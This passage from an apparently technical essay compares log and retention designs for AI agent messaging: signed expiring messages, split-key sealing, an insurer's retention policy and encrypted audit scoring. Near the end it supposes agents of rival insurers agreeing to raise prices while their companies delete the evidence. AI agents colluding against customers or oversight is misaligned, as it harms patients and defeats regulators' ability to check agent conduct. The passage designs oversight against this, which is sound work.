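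When a sender's message goes to another organisation, the sender can attach retention terms to it. Chapman (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, proposes a format in which each message contains an identifier, the sender's identity, the time, the content, a purpose and usually an expiry time. The sender signs all of these together. The hospital's agent could send the surgery date with claim review as the purpose and an expiry time 30 days later.

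Before acting on the message, the insurer's agent must check, in this order:

1. the format
2. the signature
3. that the signer is also the member of the encrypted session who sent it
4. the expiry time
5. that it has not accepted the same message before
6. that the purpose is on the insurer's own list of permitted purposes

The insurer must not use the content for anything else or keep it after expiry, unless the law independently requires it to.

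What anyone can prove afterwards depends on who kept the message:

| Who kept the full message | What remains provable |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Almost nothing; the insurer may have the identifier, which it kept to reject repeats |
| The hospital | What the hospital signed, but not that the insurer received it |
| The insurer | What the hospital signed, and that the insurer kept it past the expiry time |

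The signature covers the content, so nobody can check it once the content is gone. Anyone with a full copy of the message can check the signature years later without contacting either party, because the sender's identity contains its public key.

Chapman accepts that a receiver can ignore the expiry, but a surviving copy then proves which terms the receiver broke. This helps only if somebody finds the copy. The draft does not include a signed receipt for a salted hash, but the hospital and insurer could add one to preserve better evidence, since it would outlast the text.

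Early testing found that the draft's own software ignored a message's lifetime if the message also had a fixed expiry date, so a sender could give a message a short lifetime but a distant expiry date. The draft now requires software to apply whichever comes first. Chapman is the draft's sole author, and it is not an IETF standard. It expires on 2 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

### The designs compared

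A check that runs as a message passes works with every design, so the table covers only monitoring that needs many messages at once.

| Design | Who can read what remains | Monitoring across messages | Reconstruction | Evidence of responsibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Staff with log access | Good with pseudonyms | Good with pseudonyms | Weak without a hash of the original | Missed names |
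| Metadata only | Staff with log access | Traffic patterns | Order of events | Who assigned what | Wording is gone |
| Salted hash | Nobody | None | None without a copy | Proves a copy is genuine | Copy or salt may be lost |
| Split key | Any two holders | Poor | Full | Strong with outside hashes | Collusion or lost shares |
| Incident trigger | Staff with log access | Recent messages | Full for what survives | Good if tamper-evident | Late discovery |
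| Random sample | Audit staff | Common faults | Sampled claims only | Sampled claims only | Misses most disputes |
| Aggregates | Analysts | Good for common patterns | None | None | Errors are hard to check |
| Expiring message | Whoever keeps a copy | None after expiry | None after expiry | Strong if a copy survives | Receiver can ignore expiry |

### A policy for the insurer

The insurer can combine several designs, since none is enough alone. The harness checks each message as it passes. It compares surgery dates with the hospital's letter, stops unexplained changes to bank accounts, and removes passwords. Staff can read the text for 30 days. After that, only the sealed copy remains, until day 183. The insurer keeps salted hashes, metadata and the result of each check for three years.

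| Store | Size | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text, up to day 30 | 300,000 messages | The text for 7,500 claims |
| Sealed text, days 31 to 183 | 1.53 million messages | Nothing readable without two key shares |
| Hashes, metadata and check results, three years | 10.95 million records | Who handled about 274,000 claims, and when, but no text |

A thief who copies all three stores can read 84% fewer messages than if the insurer had kept 183 days of plain text. A thief who also obtained two key shares could read all 1.83 million. The figures also assume that no readable copies survive elsewhere. The insurer's 90-day backups would undo the 30-day limit unless the insurer encrypted the readable store too and destroyed each key on time.

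The metadata store is the hardest to justify under the GDPR because its records contain claim numbers. If the insurer kept metadata on paid claims for 183 days and on refused claims for three years, the store would shrink to about 2.7 million records.

With a 45-day average delay, the insurer could investigate as follows:

| Time until discovery | Share of incidents | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
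| Up to 30 days | About half | Read and search all the text |
| 31 to 183 days | About half | Open a claim with another key holder |
| Over 183 days | About 2% | Establish the order of events, review check results, and verify copies that others kept |

Suppose the claimant complains about the refused physiotherapy on 15 July, 127 days after the intake agent's message. The complaint stops deletion of the claim's forty messages. The insurer and the auditor open them and find that the intake agent gave the surgery date as 3 May. The hash the hospital saved in March shows that nobody has changed the message since. For refused claims, the 183 days should run from the refusal.

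A wider search is harder. Suppose the insurer learns in July that a software update made the intake agent swap dates. The stored check results identify the affected claims, but only if the checks covered dates. Otherwise, the insurer would have to ask another key holder to open as many as 38,250 sealed claims. Opening a random 400 first would show how common the fault was.

The policy also creates work for the other holders. The insurer refuses about 25 claims a day. If one refusal in twenty leads to a request to open sealed messages, the holders will handle about nine requests a week. They should create a new shared key each week and delete their shares of the old one once its messages reach the limit. Before deleting those shares, they have to use the current key to reseal the messages for any claim under a hold.

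### A coding team and two rival insurers

A small team whose agents write an internal website needs much less. Its version-control system already records every accepted change, the team can rerun a failed task, and no outsider is likely to dispute the result. The main risk is leaked passwords, which *Soei* found in more than a third of sessions. The team should filter passwords out of the transcripts before storing them, keep the transcripts in readable form for 30 days, and suspend deletion after an incident. The filter and any checks need a readable copy of the agents' instructions, which Codex may not provide. Outside key holders would not be worth the effort unless the agents gain access to customer data or live systems.

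Agents from rival companies need more protection than the insurer's own agents. Suppose two insurers' agents negotiate how to divide the bill for a patient both companies cover. Neither company will trust the other's log, and each has prices that the other should not see. The agents should sign their messages and receipts, use short expiry times, and keep the sealed record outside both companies.

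An outside auditing service can check an agent's actions immediately without seeing the text. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes SealCall, in which a company turns an agent's action into numbers and encrypts them. The auditing service computes a risk score without a decryption key, and the company decrypts the score and decides what to do. This protects trade secrets, but a company that benefits from collusion could ignore a high score.

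Both insurers might also want evidence deleted, for example if their agents had agreed to raise prices. If the two companies and an auditor each held one share, and any two shares could open the record, the companies could make it unreadable by deleting theirs. A regulator should therefore hold a fourth share, with any two still enough to open the record. Even if both companies deleted theirs, the auditor and the regulator could read what the agents had agreed.
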